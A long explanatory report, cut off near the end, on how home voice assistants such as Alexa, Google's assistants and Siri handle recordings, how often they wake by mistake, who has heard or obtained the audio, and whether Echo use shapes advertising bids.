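# Privacy risks from voice assistants in the home: where the data goes and what users expect

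## How does a home voice assistant handle what it hears?

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests. In the home, people often talk to one through a smart speaker, a device with microphones, a loudspeaker and an internet connection. Amazon's Echo speakers run Alexa, Google's Nest speakers run Google Assistant or its newer replacement, Gemini for Home, and Apple's HomePod runs Siri. People use them to set timers, play music, switch lights on and keep shopping lists. The speaker recognises a word or phrase and then usually sends sound over the internet to the provider, the company that runs the assistant, and most of the privacy risks begin with that transfer. The provider's computers then work out what the person wanted.

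It is hard to say how many homes have a voice assistant, because the usual figures are old and count different things. Pew Research Center surveyed US adults in June 2019 and found that a quarter had a smart speaker at home. The share was 34% in households earning $75,000 or more and 15% in those earning under $30,000. *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices* (Malkin, Egelman and Wagner, 2019) cited reports that 86 million smart speakers were sold in 2018. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) put the number of Echo devices in the United States at 46 million. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 142 million US users of voice assistants, but people can use an assistant on a phone or a watch without owning a speaker. Pew's survey also left out children,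 though a speaker picks up their voices as readily as its owner's.

### From the microphone to the provider

An Echo speaker's microphones are already on when someone says, "Alexa, add nappies to my shopping list." Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), a paper for business customers, describes step by step what the Echo speakers of that year did with the sound. The Echo held a short stretch of audio in temporary memory and continuously overwrote it. Several algorithms compared the acoustic patterns in this audio with those of the wake word, the word or phrase that is meant to start a recording ("Alexa", unless the owner has picked another). If they found no match, the speaker sent no audio to Amazon and wrote none to lasting storage.

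A button on the speaker disconnects the microphones. Amazon wired the circuit so that power can reach either the microphones or the red light on the button, but not both. This is one of the few claims in the paper that an outsider could check with a multimeter.

When an Amazon Echo detects a match for its wake word, it turns on a blue light and streams audio to Amazon's servers over an encrypted connection, starting from a fraction of a second before the wake word. It also combines the signals from its microphones to favour speech from one direction over noise from the others. More powerful software on the servers checks for the wake word again, and Amazon stops processing the audio if this check fails.

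The second check takes place after the sound has left the house. A misactivation, a recording that starts when nobody said the wake word, therefore still puts some audio on Amazon's servers, even if Amazon's software catches the mistake at once. Amazon tells customers in its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* that they can find and delete audio from such "false wakes" in their history, so it does store at least some of it. Amazon's servers also determine when the request has ended and close the stream, so the speaker controls when a recording starts but has little control over its length.

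The other two providers describe the same division of labour. According to Google, Gemini for Home stays in standby and sends no speech until it detects an activation, which can be "Hey Google", a similar sound or an accidental press. According to Apple's *HomePod privacy and security*, saying "Hey Siri" or holding a finger on top of the speaker activates HomePod.

### From sound to shopping list

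Once the audio reaches Amazon, speech recognition software turns it into several candidate texts, each with a confidence score. In Amazon's example, the software produces both "what is the weather in menlo park" and "watt is the whether in men lo park" from a weather request. Alexa acts on the candidate with the highest score. Amazon stores that text and displays it in the Alexa app, so the company now holds both a recording and a transcript.

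A recording can reveal a speaker's age, health or mood, as Iqbal and colleagues point out, while a transcript reveals only the words. They also identify interaction data, which shows what a person asked for, which app handled it and when, but includes no audio. Knowing that someone opened a health app every night for a month may reveal more about them than most of what they said to it.

Software then interprets the sentence by sorting it into an intent (the goal) and slots (the details). Here the intent is to add something to a list, and the slots are "nappies" and "shopping". Amazon stored this structured version too, for machine learning. Malkin and colleagues caution that the exact process is proprietary and that one model may do several of the steps at once. The result is still a short, searchable fact attached to a customer account, and here it suggests there is a baby in the house.

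The user's account also holds a name, an address, an order history and payment details, and may include a voiceprint. If a customer sets up what Amazon calls a voice ID, the company builds an acoustic model of their voice, stores it in its cloud, and deletes it if Alexa has not recognised the voice for 18 months.

A shopping list is one of Amazon's own features, so the request could end there. If the person had asked a supermarket's app to order the nappies, the request would also have involved a third party, meaning a person or organisation other than the household or the provider. Alexa apps are called skills. Other companies make most of them, and users open them by voice. A skill normally receives the interpreted request, not the raw audio. Sources disagree about how much of the wording it receives. Iqbal and colleagues wrote that skills get only keywords from the transcript, while Malkin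 and colleagues wrote that they get the parsed data and a transcript of the whole utterance. Amazon now tells customers that the content it sends "may include text transcripts", so it is safest to assume that a skill maker can read the full sentence.

The Voice Comments feature is an exception to the rule about audio. It lets a listener record a message of up to 40 seconds for a radio or podcast host. Amazon sends the recording to the skill maker, and the listener cannot delete it afterwards.

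Amazon limits what a skill maker learns about who is speaking. Under the arrangement Amazon described in 2018, each skill receives a token that stands in for the customer's identity. The token stays the same across visits but differs between skills, so two skill makers cannot use it to match their customer records. They could still match customers by email address if a customer had given both the same one. A purchase through a skill can involve sharing a name, email address, phone number, shipping and billing addresses, and the last four digits of a card.

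If a user makes a request without naming a skill, Amazon may send its content to several skills and open the one that seems best able to answer. More than one company can therefore receive a request that the user addressed only to Alexa.

The skill or Amazon's own software writes the reply as text. Amazon stores the text, converts it to speech and streams the audio to the speaker in the kitchen. By the time the speaker confirms that nappies are on the list, Amazon may hold the recording, the transcript, the intent and slots, the reply and the new list entry.

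The records of a request are not all deleted at the same time. Malkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that the companies kept audio and transcripts indefinitely by default. Amazon's customers can now choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save recordings at all, in which case Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. Deleting a request does not remove items it added to a shopping list or copies that a skill maker has kept, and Amazon may continue to use systems it has already trained on the data.

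### Who can receive the data

| Recipient | What can reach it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Audio, transcript, interaction data, account details, any voiceprint | Whenever its servers handle a request |
| Skill maker | Interpreted request, perhaps the transcript; personal details with permission | When a request goes to its skill |
| Hosting and analytics companies | Whatever the skill maker stores with them or reports to them | When a skill relies on their services |
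| Advertisers and advertising services | Advertising identifiers and interaction data; in some cases only the chance to reach a chosen audience | When a skill carries ads or a company uses requests to target them |
| Human reviewers | Samples of transcripts; audio under narrower conditions | When a provider checks or improves its software |
| Police | Whatever the provider has stored | When the provider answers a legal demand |
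| Other people on the account | Request history, lists, saved notes | When they open the app or ask the speaker |

A company can use a request to choose an advertisement without showing the request to the advertiser. Amazon gives the example of a customer who asks Alexa to order paper towels and might then see or hear advertisements for cleaning products. Amazon also gives skill makers and content providers, such as radio services, an advertising ID for each customer, which is different for each company and device. Customers can tell these companies not to use the ID for targeting, but the companies still receive it for other purposes, such as detecting fraud, and it is up to them to honour that choice.

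Once recordings exist, police can ask for them, and Malkin and colleagues noted that investigators already had. In its 2018 paper for business customers, Amazon promised to disclose content to governments only when the law or a binding order required it, and to notify the customer unless doing so was unlawful.

### What the generative assistants change

Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home use generative AI to hold longer conversations. Requests still go from the speaker to the cloud, but they no longer always begin with the wake word.

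On the older Alexa, the microphone reopened without a wake word when Alexa had asked a question ("Timer for how long?") or when the owner had switched on a setting named Follow-Up Mode. Amazon now switches that mode on for everyone who joins Alexa+, and leaves it on if they later return to the older Alexa. On some Echo Show models, which have a screen and a camera, a person can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word if the camera detects them facing the screen. Amazon acknowledges that when someone gets an answer and then turns to talk to another person in the room, Alexa can mistake the remark for a follow-up. Gemini for Home likewise keeps the microphone active during Gemini Live, its mode for open-ended conversation, and after certain other requests, until a brief period of inactivity has passed. Google asks owners to make sure that others in the home know this. Malkin and colleagues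 had predicted a gradual move from wake words towards continuous listening. These modes are only a small step in that direction, because a conversation still has to start with an activation.

With Alexa+, Amazon can also carry a preference from one conversation into another, so a remark about liking Thai food can shape a later restaurant suggestion. Customers can send Alexa documents and emails, and Amazon may keep extracted text or a summary even after the customer deletes the original. Anyone who uses the household's devices may be able to access notes that a customer asks Alexa to remember. This is convenient for a shared door code, but it could reveal private information such as a medical appointment.

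The most far-reaching change is in what Amazon shares with outside companies. A skill used to receive roughly what the customer had just said to it. When a customer uses a skill on Alexa+, Amazon may also share "other relevant information from your interactions with our services". In Amazon's example, a customer asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Amazon passes on facts from earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beach destinations. Amazon does not define "relevant" there, so information about nappies might count as relevant to a supermarket.

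New generative AI features rely more on the provider's servers. Gizmodo reported that in March 2025 Amazon withdrew an option that let a few Echo models process speech on the device itself, citing the demands of generative AI.

Google's terms for Gemini for Home are stricter in some respects than those for the assistant it replaces. Google collects transcripts of requests and replies, the names of rooms, devices and home members, the state of devices, location, and anything a user asked the assistant to remember. It collects recordings only from users who have turned on a setting that allows it. If a setting called Home History is on, Google keeps this activity for 18 months by default and may train generative models on it; if the setting is off, Google keeps the activity for up to 24 hours. When Google cannot identify a guest, it stores the guest's transcripts temporarily and does not train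 its models on them.

Google states that it does not use interactions with Gemini for Home to show ads, but it can use the text of requests to the older Google Assistant to personalise ads. A household's terms may therefore change when it upgrades the assistant. This commitment covers only Gemini for Home, so a request to play a song falls under the terms of whichever service plays it.

### How Siri differs

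Apple differs from other providers mainly by not linking requests to the customer's account. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026) says that some requests never leave the device and that others go to Apple's servers as audio, which the company does not store unless the user opts in. Apple does store transcripts, each under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the Apple Account. It may keep them for up to two years, and longer for the small subset its reviewers have examined. If a user opts in to audio storage, only Apple employees can listen to the recordings, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*.

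A changing identifier should make it hard to assemble one household's requests into a history like the one an Alexa account offers its owner. It offers less protection when the request itself contains a name. Siri may also send Apple context with a request, including contact names, relationships such as "my dad" and the names of people who share the home. Apple states that it neither sells this information nor builds marketing profiles from it.

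Apple (2026) announced its own generative version, Siri AI, in June. It can access a user's messages, emails and photos, act across apps, and sync conversation history through iCloud, Apple's online storage. Requests too large for the device go to servers Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that personal data is not stored there and that neither it nor anyone else can access the data. It invites outside experts to verify this, which goes further than a privacy policy. For questions that need fresh information from the web, Apple refers users to separate terms for its search service.

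Little of this had reached smart speakers by the start of December 2026. According to AppleInsider's *HomePod mini 2 gets Siri AI, iPhone Duo face unlocks explained* (2026), developers could try Siri AI on the HomePod mini 2 from late November if they paired it with a suitable iPhone or iPad. Pandey (2026) expected a general release in December, in *HomePod mini 2's biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta*. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini* that the original model will not get it. The terms for the older Siri will therefore continue to matter for years.

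### Three ways of knowing where data goes

This account of what happens on the providers' servers comes almost entirely from the providers. Researchers can check parts of it from outside in two ways.

One way to trace the data is to record a speaker's network traffic. Iqbal and colleagues built a router from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and recorded the endpoints, or internet addresses, that their Echo speakers contacted while they installed and used skills. They matched the addresses to domain names and the domain names to companies. This directly shows that a speaker contacted a particular company at a particular moment. It does not show what the speaker sent, because the traffic is encrypted, and it misses anything that Amazon passes from its own servers to another company's. If someone asked an Echo about nappies, the router would record the Echo contacting Amazon just after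 the wake word, but not the mention of nappies or any skill maker that Amazon contacted from its cloud.

Researchers can also infer a data flow from its effects. The same team set up test accounts with made-up interests, or personas. Nine used skills from a single category each, such as fashion or dating, and a tenth used none. The team then visited the same websites through each account and compared the advertisements and how much advertisers bid to show them. If the fashion account attracts different bids while the equipment and location stay the same, the likely cause is use of the Echo data, although bids also vary with the day and the website. A higher bid also doesn't show the path the data took.

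The remaining evidence is what companies state in privacy policies, in court or in reply to data access requests, which legally oblige a company to give a person the data it holds on them. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used such requests to study how providers categorise their users, because providers do this in the cloud, where researchers cannot observe it by monitoring a router. A reply to a request is better evidence than a policy because it concerns a real account and the researchers know exactly what they said to the speaker beforehand, though they still depend on the company to hand over everything. A policy mostly sets out what a company permits itself to do. For example, Amazon writes that it "may share" relevant information with skill makers, but a customer cannot tell from that whether it has ever shared theirs.

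## How often do speakers record by mistake, and who has heard the recordings?

Outsiders can check accidental recording more easily than most of what providers do. A speaker lights up when it starts to stream audio, so researchers can play speech that lacks the wake word and count how often the light comes on. Two teams ran long tests of this kind in 2019 and 2020. Both found that speakers fairly often start recording without the wake word, but neither found a speaker that records all day.

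### Why the detector makes mistakes

A speaker's software can only estimate how likely it is that a sound was the wake word, and it starts recording when that score passes a threshold set by the manufacturer. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of a first-generation Echo and found that it scored sounds from 0 to 1 and started recording above 0.57. Between 0.1 and 0.57, the Echo registered a "NearMiss" and sent no audio. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or handling a call, presumably because its own noise makes a real "Alexa" harder to detect.

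Suppose someone calls "Alexa" across a noisy kitchen and scores 0.5, while a television character says "a lesson" and scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.57, the speaker would ignore the person and record the television. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would make it respond to the person, but it would also record more of the television. Raising it to 0.65 would prevent the recording of "a lesson", but the speaker would miss more real requests.

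Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), of Samsung Research America, measured this trade-off in *Not All Speech Is Intent*. They tested a filter that rechecks activations after speech recognition has produced a transcript, using 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant that people had labelled as intended or accidental. At one setting, the filter caught 55% of the accidental activations but also blocked 21% of real requests made in difficult conditions, such as over background noise. A more cautious setting blocked only 11% of those requests but caught only 25% of the accidents. The team then added a component that learns from users' reactions, such as saying "stop". At the cautious setting, this version caught 41% of the accidents and blocked 6.5% of the difficult requests. Better software can therefore reduce both kinds of error, though this filter still missed most of the accidents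 at that setting.

Designers have to decide whether false activations or misses matter more. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a voice-controlled wearable designed to favour fewer false activations, because a user can repeat a missed wake word. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) allows its detector up to one false alarm for every two hours of speech and minimises misses within that limit.

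Even a very accurate detector sometimes wakes by mistake because it makes so many decisions. In *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over Alexa recordings, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington gave figures in a footnote to its *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). By those figures, an Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month, or roughly once a second, and wakes falsely about once in a million decisions. That works out at two or three false wakes a month.

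### What happened when researchers played television to speakers

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, used Netflix shows because they provided a lot of natural speech from many different voices, with a transcript. They put seven smart speakers in a cabinet insulated from outside noise: a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, four Echo Dots from two generations and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana. They then played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 series through ordinary loudspeakers, at about the volume of a casual conversation. To detect activations, they filmed the smart speakers' lights, monitored network traffic and checked the recordings that Amazon and Google listed in the test accounts. They discarded an activation if the wake word appeared in the subtitles within 20 seconds of it.

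Dubois and colleagues played all their test audio twice in Boston and twice in London. In Boston, the Invoke had 54 distinct misactivations, an Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had 53, and the HomePod had 51. Their website lists the rates as 0.40 per hour for the Invoke and the Echo Dot and 0.38 for the HomePod.

Those rates are a little too high. The team pooled both rounds of listening and counted a misactivation once if it occurred in either. Dividing the Invoke's 54 misactivations by its rate of 0.40 per hour gives about 134 hours, but the speakers listened for 268 hours. The Invoke's rate for a single hour of television must therefore be between 0.20 and 0.40.

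The study's most quoted figure, 0.95 misactivations per hour, is the highest rate for any one speaker during any one TV series. The paper lists the speaker and series as an Echo Dot and *Riverdale*, but the website lists them as a Google Home Mini and *The West Wing*. An earlier headline in *The Independent* put the figure at up to 19 misactivations a day. At the time, the team had published only preliminary findings, which it has since replaced.

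Most misactivations were short. On the HomePod and on second-generation Echo Dots set to "Alexa" or "Computer", half lasted at least four seconds, which can be long enough to record a name or a diagnosis. One in ten lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod and at least nine seconds on the Google Home Mini. The longest lasted 43 seconds, but it happened in only one run and the team treated it as an outlier.

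Most misactivations did not recur consistently. The team replayed the passages that had caused them ten more times, or twice for the Invoke because Cortana's service had failed. Most passages set off a speaker in fewer than a quarter of the runs. Only about a fifth of the Google Home Mini's misactivations, and slightly fewer of the HomePod's, recurred in more than three quarters of the runs. The tests in Boston and London had at most five misactivations in common on any device. A household therefore could not protect itself by learning a list of words to avoid.

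"I'm sorry" could be mistaken for "Hey Siri", and "pickle" for "Echo". Spanish dialogue and mumbled English caused more accidental activations than clear English, so people who have a strong accent or sit further from the device may face more accidental recordings. Nobody has tested that with real households here, and the evidence comes mainly from the TV show *Narcos*.

### A second test, and some real dinner parties

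Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers, seven of them set to English. They put the speakers in a soundproof chamber about a metre from a loudspeaker and taped a light sensor over each indicator. They then played 24-hour samples of television, news and speech recordings twice each. They replayed every suspicious passage ten times, and two people checked that the wake word was absent. Unlike Dubois and colleagues, they excluded related words, so "Alexander" did not count as a mistake for "Alexa".

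One sample, recorded at four-person dinner parties in real homes, is the closest in either study to what a kitchen speaker would normally pick up. The hourly rates below are the totals divided by 312 hours of material. They have the same weakness as the earlier rates, because the smart speakers had two chances to be triggered by each passage.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 13 days of audio | Per hour of audio | In the day of dinner parties |
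|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Alexa | 100 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Computer | 80 | 0.26 | 3 |
| Amazon | 67 | 0.21 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0.14 | 0 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 0.07 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 0.03 | 1 |

The speakers ranked differently at the dinner parties. "Alexa" triggered by mistake 99 times in the other 12 days and once at the parties, while Google's speaker made nearly a third of its errors there. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to treat an error rate measured with television as the rate for a home. The parties also had less speech per hour, which lowers the chance of a mistake.

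The two studies' results differ most for the HomePod, which was among the worst devices in one and the best in the other. The counting rules may explain part of this, because the stricter check excluded any trigger that never recurred in ten replays, and the HomePod's triggers did not recur reliably. The choice of programmes may explain some of the rest. Consumer Reports' *Smart Speakers That Listen When They Shouldn't* described an early run by the Boston researchers in which four Echo speakers made 63 mistakes during 21 hours of audiobooks, but only 10 during nine episodes of *Gilmore Girls*.

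Schönherr and colleagues also estimated that, for many wake words, the provider's second check misses about half of mistaken activations. Microsoft's check let through only 8 of Cortana's 197 errors, not counting those from the dinner parties. The Echo uploads one or two seconds of sound even when the check works, and the upload can easily last ten seconds or more when it fails.

### Are the newer speakers any better?

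Both teams tested devices running software from 2019 and early 2020, before Alexa+ and Gemini for Home existed. No comparable independent test of those assistants seems to have appeared. In June 2026, Google told customers that Gemini for Home had become better at ignoring accidental triggers (McNeal, 2026, *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*), but it gave no rate.

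The most recent figures come from the *Garner* case, in which the plaintiffs pointed to evidence of hundreds of millions of false wakes since Alexa's launch, an average of one to three per device per month. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington did not decide whether the figures were accurate, because at that stage it had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. Amazon described false wakes internally as "exceedingly rare" but decided against telling the public that they were "very rare", because most people would eventually experience one.

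One to three false wakes a month is far below the laboratory rates. A speaker that misfired 0.32 times an hour during four hours of television a day would do so about 38 times a month. Better detectors could explain some of the difference, but so could the fact that the monthly average covers every device, including those in spare rooms and bedrooms that pick up little speech. The court noted that the rate must vary widely with the setting, and that a household that includes someone named Alexa or owns a Lexus might have false wakes daily.

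Follow-Up Mode, now on by default with Alexa+, also makes accidental recordings harder to define, because a stray remark after Alexa answers can reach Amazon even when the wake-word detector has made no error. A study that counted only misactivations would miss these recordings.

### Do speakers upload everything?

For the devices the researchers examined, the tests are strong evidence against some owners' suspicion that their speaker sends everything it picks up to the provider. McClure (2026) explained in *The Reason Your Amazon Alexa Devices Are Always Listening* that listening constantly for the wake word is different from recording constantly.

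Dubois and colleagues left their speakers idle for a week and measured the traffic. The busiest second from an Echo Dot reached 8.9 kilobytes, while the smallest peak during a real request was 15.5 kilobytes. An Echo Dot that streamed all day the way it streams a request would have stood out. But compressed speech could fit within the idle traffic, so traffic volume alone can't rule out constant streaming. The method didn't work for the HomePod, because its background traffic sometimes exceeded the traffic from a request.

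Breaking into the Echo gave stronger evidence, because it let Schönherr and colleagues decrypt what that model sent. The Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Traffic patterns suggested the same for the other speakers except Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload sounds close to its wake word for a second check without lighting up.

Amazon had also given the Echo a list of 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of Amazon's own commercials, to stop advertisements from waking it. The speaker periodically reported which ones it had detected, so Amazon could in principle learn that a television in the room had shown a particular advertisement without receiving any recording.

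The lights and account histories were mostly accurate too. For Amazon's and Google's speakers, between 96% and 99% of misactivations appeared both on camera and in the list of recordings customers can see. Four appeared on camera but not in the list, and three of those left signs of an audio upload. Faults can suddenly change what a speaker sends. Dubois and colleagues mentioned an earlier bug that made some Google Home Minis transmit audio continuously. A future software update could also change what speakers upload, but the traffic measured in these tests does not support the claim that the speakers uploaded everything.

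### Who listened to the recordings

Until 2019 few customers realised that people might listen to their recordings. In April that year Matt Day, Giles Turner and Natalia Drozdiak reported for Bloomberg that Amazon employed a worldwide team to transcribe and label Alexa clips to help the software learn from its errors. Some reviewers handled up to 1,000 clips a shift. One of Bloomberg's sources said that each reviewer had to transcribe up to 100 clips a day that were triggered by accident or recorded without a wake word. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, a study of attitudes to voice assistants, noted that the staff also had access to sensitive details such as customers' home addresses.

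In July the Flemish broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant clips from a contractor. Its journalists found 153 in which nobody had clearly said the wake phrase. Some of the people recorded gave their address or other identifying details, which weakened Google's assurance that it did not link the clips to accounts. Two weeks later a contractor told *The Guardian* that people reviewing Siri clips regularly heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex. The HomePod and the Apple Watch were the main sources of accidental recordings.

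The companies replied that the samples were small. Google put its share at about 0.2% of audio clips, and Apple put its share at less than 1% of daily Siri activations. Amazon said only that it used "an extremely small sample", and it still uses that wording, without a number, in its advice to customers. Small samples do not resolve the complaint that the people in the recordings had not known about the practice. The figures also cover all clips, and the share for accidental recordings could be higher, because a provider trying to fix its wake-word detector has a reason to pick those more often.

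All three companies changed their rules within weeks. Amazon let customers exclude their recordings from human review, but left review on by default. Google paused review in the European Union and later asked users to opt in before it kept their audio. Apple suspended review and apologised, then resumed it using only its own employees and recordings from people who had agreed. According to TechRepublic's *Google to Pay $68M in Privacy Lawsuit Over Recorded Conversations* (2026), Apple later agreed to pay $95 million and Google $68 million to settle lawsuits over accidental recordings, and both denied wrongdoing.

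### How likely is it that someone hears yours?

Multiplying misactivations per hour of speech, hours of speech per year, and the share of clips that people review gives a rough estimate of how many accidental recordings people hear each year. A home with one speaker and four hours a day of conversation or television within its range has 1,460 hours of speech a year. At the highest average rate in the Boston test, 0.40 per hour, the speaker would activate by mistake 584 times a year. If people reviewed 0.2% of those clips, they would hear about 1.2 a year.

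Changing the inputs moves the answer a long way.

| Rate used | Misactivations a year | Clips heard if people review 0.2% | Clips heard if people review 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 per hour (television, Dubois and colleagues) | 584 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 1 per 24 hours ("Alexa" at dinner parties, Schönherr and colleagues) | 61 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 1 to 3 per month (plaintiffs' evidence against Amazon) | 12 to 36 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

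The first two rows assume that the household's speech is as likely to cause a mistake as the test material was. The third needs no assumption about hours because it already averages over how much each device picks up. All the rows assume that the provider stores every misactivation, including those its second check rejects, that it samples accidental and intended clips at the same rate, and that the customer's settings allow human review. The expected number should now be zero for anyone who has not opted in to audio review at Google or Apple. The 0.2% is Google's figure from 2019 and the 1% is the upper limit Apple gave that year, so applying either to Amazon is a guess.

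The lower rows look more realistic for an ordinary Alexa household. Amazon produced undisputed evidence in *Garner* that no reviewer had heard any false wake from the plaintiffs' accounts. At 1.2 clips a year, reviewers would probably have heard at least one false wake across several households that had used speakers for years. Either the speakers recorded by mistake less often than the television tests suggest, or Amazon reviewed less than 0.2% of recordings.

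The chance is small for any one household, but if people reviewed 0.2% of hundreds of millions of false wakes, they heard at least several hundred thousand private moments recorded by accident.

### When recordings reached the wrong person

In two incidents in 2018, recordings were heard by people whose work did not involve reviewing them. In May, a couple in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Echo had sent a conversation they had at home about hardwood floors to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the Echo woke on a word that sounded like "Alexa" and then mistook part of the conversation for a request to send a message. Alexa asked aloud who should receive it, mistook more of the conversation for a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation, and misheard something else as "right".

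Amazon rightly called this chain of events unlikely. But the laboratory studies measured only how often speakers start recording by mistake. What can happen next depends on what the assistant can do without a firm confirmation, and the generative assistants can do more than Alexa could in 2018.

In the German case, a customer used a data access request to ask Amazon for his own records, and Amazon sent him about 1,700 recordings of a stranger. The error did not involve the wake word. The magazine *c't*, which broke the story in December 2018, reported that the customer had never used Alexa. Its journalists identified the stranger from what he said to the device, including names and requests for the local weather, and contacted him. Amazon blamed "human error", according to a *Washington Post* headline that Iqbal and colleagues cite.

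Most of those clips were probably ordinary requests, so the case shows the risk of storing recordings more than the risk of making them by accident. A few hundred routine questions were enough to identify a man and the person who lived or stayed with him. The case also shows that each data access request creates another chance for a company to send records to the wrong address.

### What the police can get

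A death in Bentonville, Arkansas, made police interest in speakers widely known. Victor Collins died in a hot tub at James Bates's home in November 2015, and prosecutors charged Bates with murder. Investigators obtained a warrant for recordings from Bates's Echo. Amazon handed over account details but resisted releasing the audio, arguing in February 2017 that the First Amendment protects users' questions to Alexa and its answers. Bates then agreed to release the recordings, so the court never ruled on that argument. Prosecutors dropped the charge later that year.

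In November 2018 a judge in New Hampshire ordered Amazon to hand over two days of recordings from an Echo in a house where two women had been killed. Investigators hoped the device had recorded part of the attack or what followed.

The measurements suggest that a speaker usually won't have recorded a violent crime by mistake. Even at 0.40 misactivations an hour, ten minutes of talk would have only about a 7% chance of starting a recording, which would probably last a few seconds. Shouting and struggle may trigger a speaker more or less often than television does, but neither study tested that. The interaction data may be more useful to the police. A request at 2:14 a.m. to turn off the lights suggests that somebody was at home and awake, even if the audio has been deleted.

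A provider can hand over only data that it has kept and can find, and finding Siri transcripts should be harder than finding an Alexa history. Amazon, Google and Apple publish counts of government demands for customer data, but those counts have traditionally covered whole accounts or groups of services. The public therefore cannot learn from them how many demands concerned a speaker, or how often the provider had any audio to give.

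## Does data from Amazon's Echo reach advertisers?

Amazon confirmed in 2022 that it uses people's interactions with Alexa to help choose which ads they see. It is much harder to find out whether Amazon also passes that data to advertisers, because nobody in the home can observe what the companies' servers send each other. The fullest attempt so far is an experiment by Iqbal and colleagues, which produced fairly good evidence that using an Echo changes what advertisers bid to reach its owner. People have since treated some of the experiment's numbers as stronger evidence than they are.

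### How the experiment worked

The team set up ten fourth-generation Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account, browser profile and IP address. Nine accounts were interest personas: connected cars, dating, fashion, pets, religion, smart homes, wine and other drinks, health and fitness, and navigation. Each persona got the 50 most-reviewed skills in its category, 450 in all. The tenth account, the control, had no skills.

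A program installed the skills through Amazon's website and granted every permission they requested. A synthetic voice then read out the sample phrases each skill's maker had listed, and said "Alexa, stop" if Alexa asked a follow-up question or talked for more than 30 seconds. Meanwhile, the router logged which endpoints each speaker contacted. Because the speakers received only scripted requests, the experiment can't test the popular suspicion that people see advertisements for flights after an Echo overhears them talking about holidays.

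To look for effects on advertising, the researchers had each account's browser visit the same 200 popular websites while logged in to Amazon. They did this six times in December 2021, after installing the skills but before using them, and 25 times between 28 December and 4 February, after using them. All ten browsers visited the sites at the same time, and the researchers counted only ad slots that loaded for every account.

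The researchers chose these websites because all 200 used header bidding. When someone opens such a page, its code requests bids from several advertising companies at once for an empty ad slot. Each company replies with a price, and the website can take the best offer. This happens in the visitor's browser just before the advertisement appears, so a researcher who controls the browser can read the bids, including the losing ones.

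Companies bid in CPM, or cost per mille, the price of a thousand views. The paper doesn't state a currency, but if the figures are in US dollars, as is usual, a bid of 0.030 is three cents for a thousand views. The team compared bids because earlier research had found that companies tend to bid more when they already know something about the visitor.

### What left the speakers

The speakers contacted Amazon while running 446 of the 450 skills, and the other four failed to load. They contacted third parties while running 31 skills. Two skills, Garmin's and the Bible app YouVersion, sent traffic to their makers' own domains.

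The router couldn't see what Amazon forwarded from its own cloud, so these low counts may leave out many outside companies that receive data. Many makers may also run their skills on Amazon's servers, which would make their traffic look like Amazon's.

Iqbal and colleagues write that 9.4% of all the traffic supported advertising or tracking, but their table adds up to 8.3%, the figure they also gave when they presented the work. The larger number seems to be left over from an earlier version of the paper, *Your Echos are Heard* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2022), which counted 7.91% of the traffic as Amazon's own advertising and tracking. The published table has 6.80%.

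By either count, most of this traffic went to Amazon. Third parties' advertising and tracking services received 1.5% of the total. "Advertising and tracking" is a broad label here, since Amazon uses the busiest address in the category to collect technical measurements from its devices.

While running 11 of the 450 skills, the speakers contacted companies other than Amazon that the paper classes as advertising or analytics providers. The most common were Megaphone and Podtrac, which specialise in audio advertising and tracking. Garmin's skill alone contacted four such services. Six of these skills were not streaming skills, so Amazon's rules restrict them from playing advertisements, and they played none. The researchers couldn't explain why those six used advertising services. Their makers may have stored audio clips with a podcast host that has tracking built in.

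Skill makers also don't always choose the servers that the Echo contacts while their skills are running. Two of the recorded contacts, made during skills called Say a Prayer and Angry Girlfriend, went to an address belonging to Philips. It seems more likely that the Echo was looking for smart light bulbs than that either skill was designed to contact Philips.

Encryption hid the contents of all this traffic. For the earlier version of their paper, Iqbal and colleagues ran Amazon's Alexa software on a Raspberry Pi so they could log the data before it was encrypted. They found lasting identifiers for the user or the skill in the traffic from 326 skills, and preferences such as language and time zone in the traffic from 434. But this device communicated only with Amazon, so they couldn't use it to see what advertising companies received. They left this experiment out of the published paper.

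### What interests Amazon inferred

Amazon lets customers download the data it holds on them, including the advertising interests it has inferred. Iqbal and colleagues asked for these files once after installing the skills and twice after using them.

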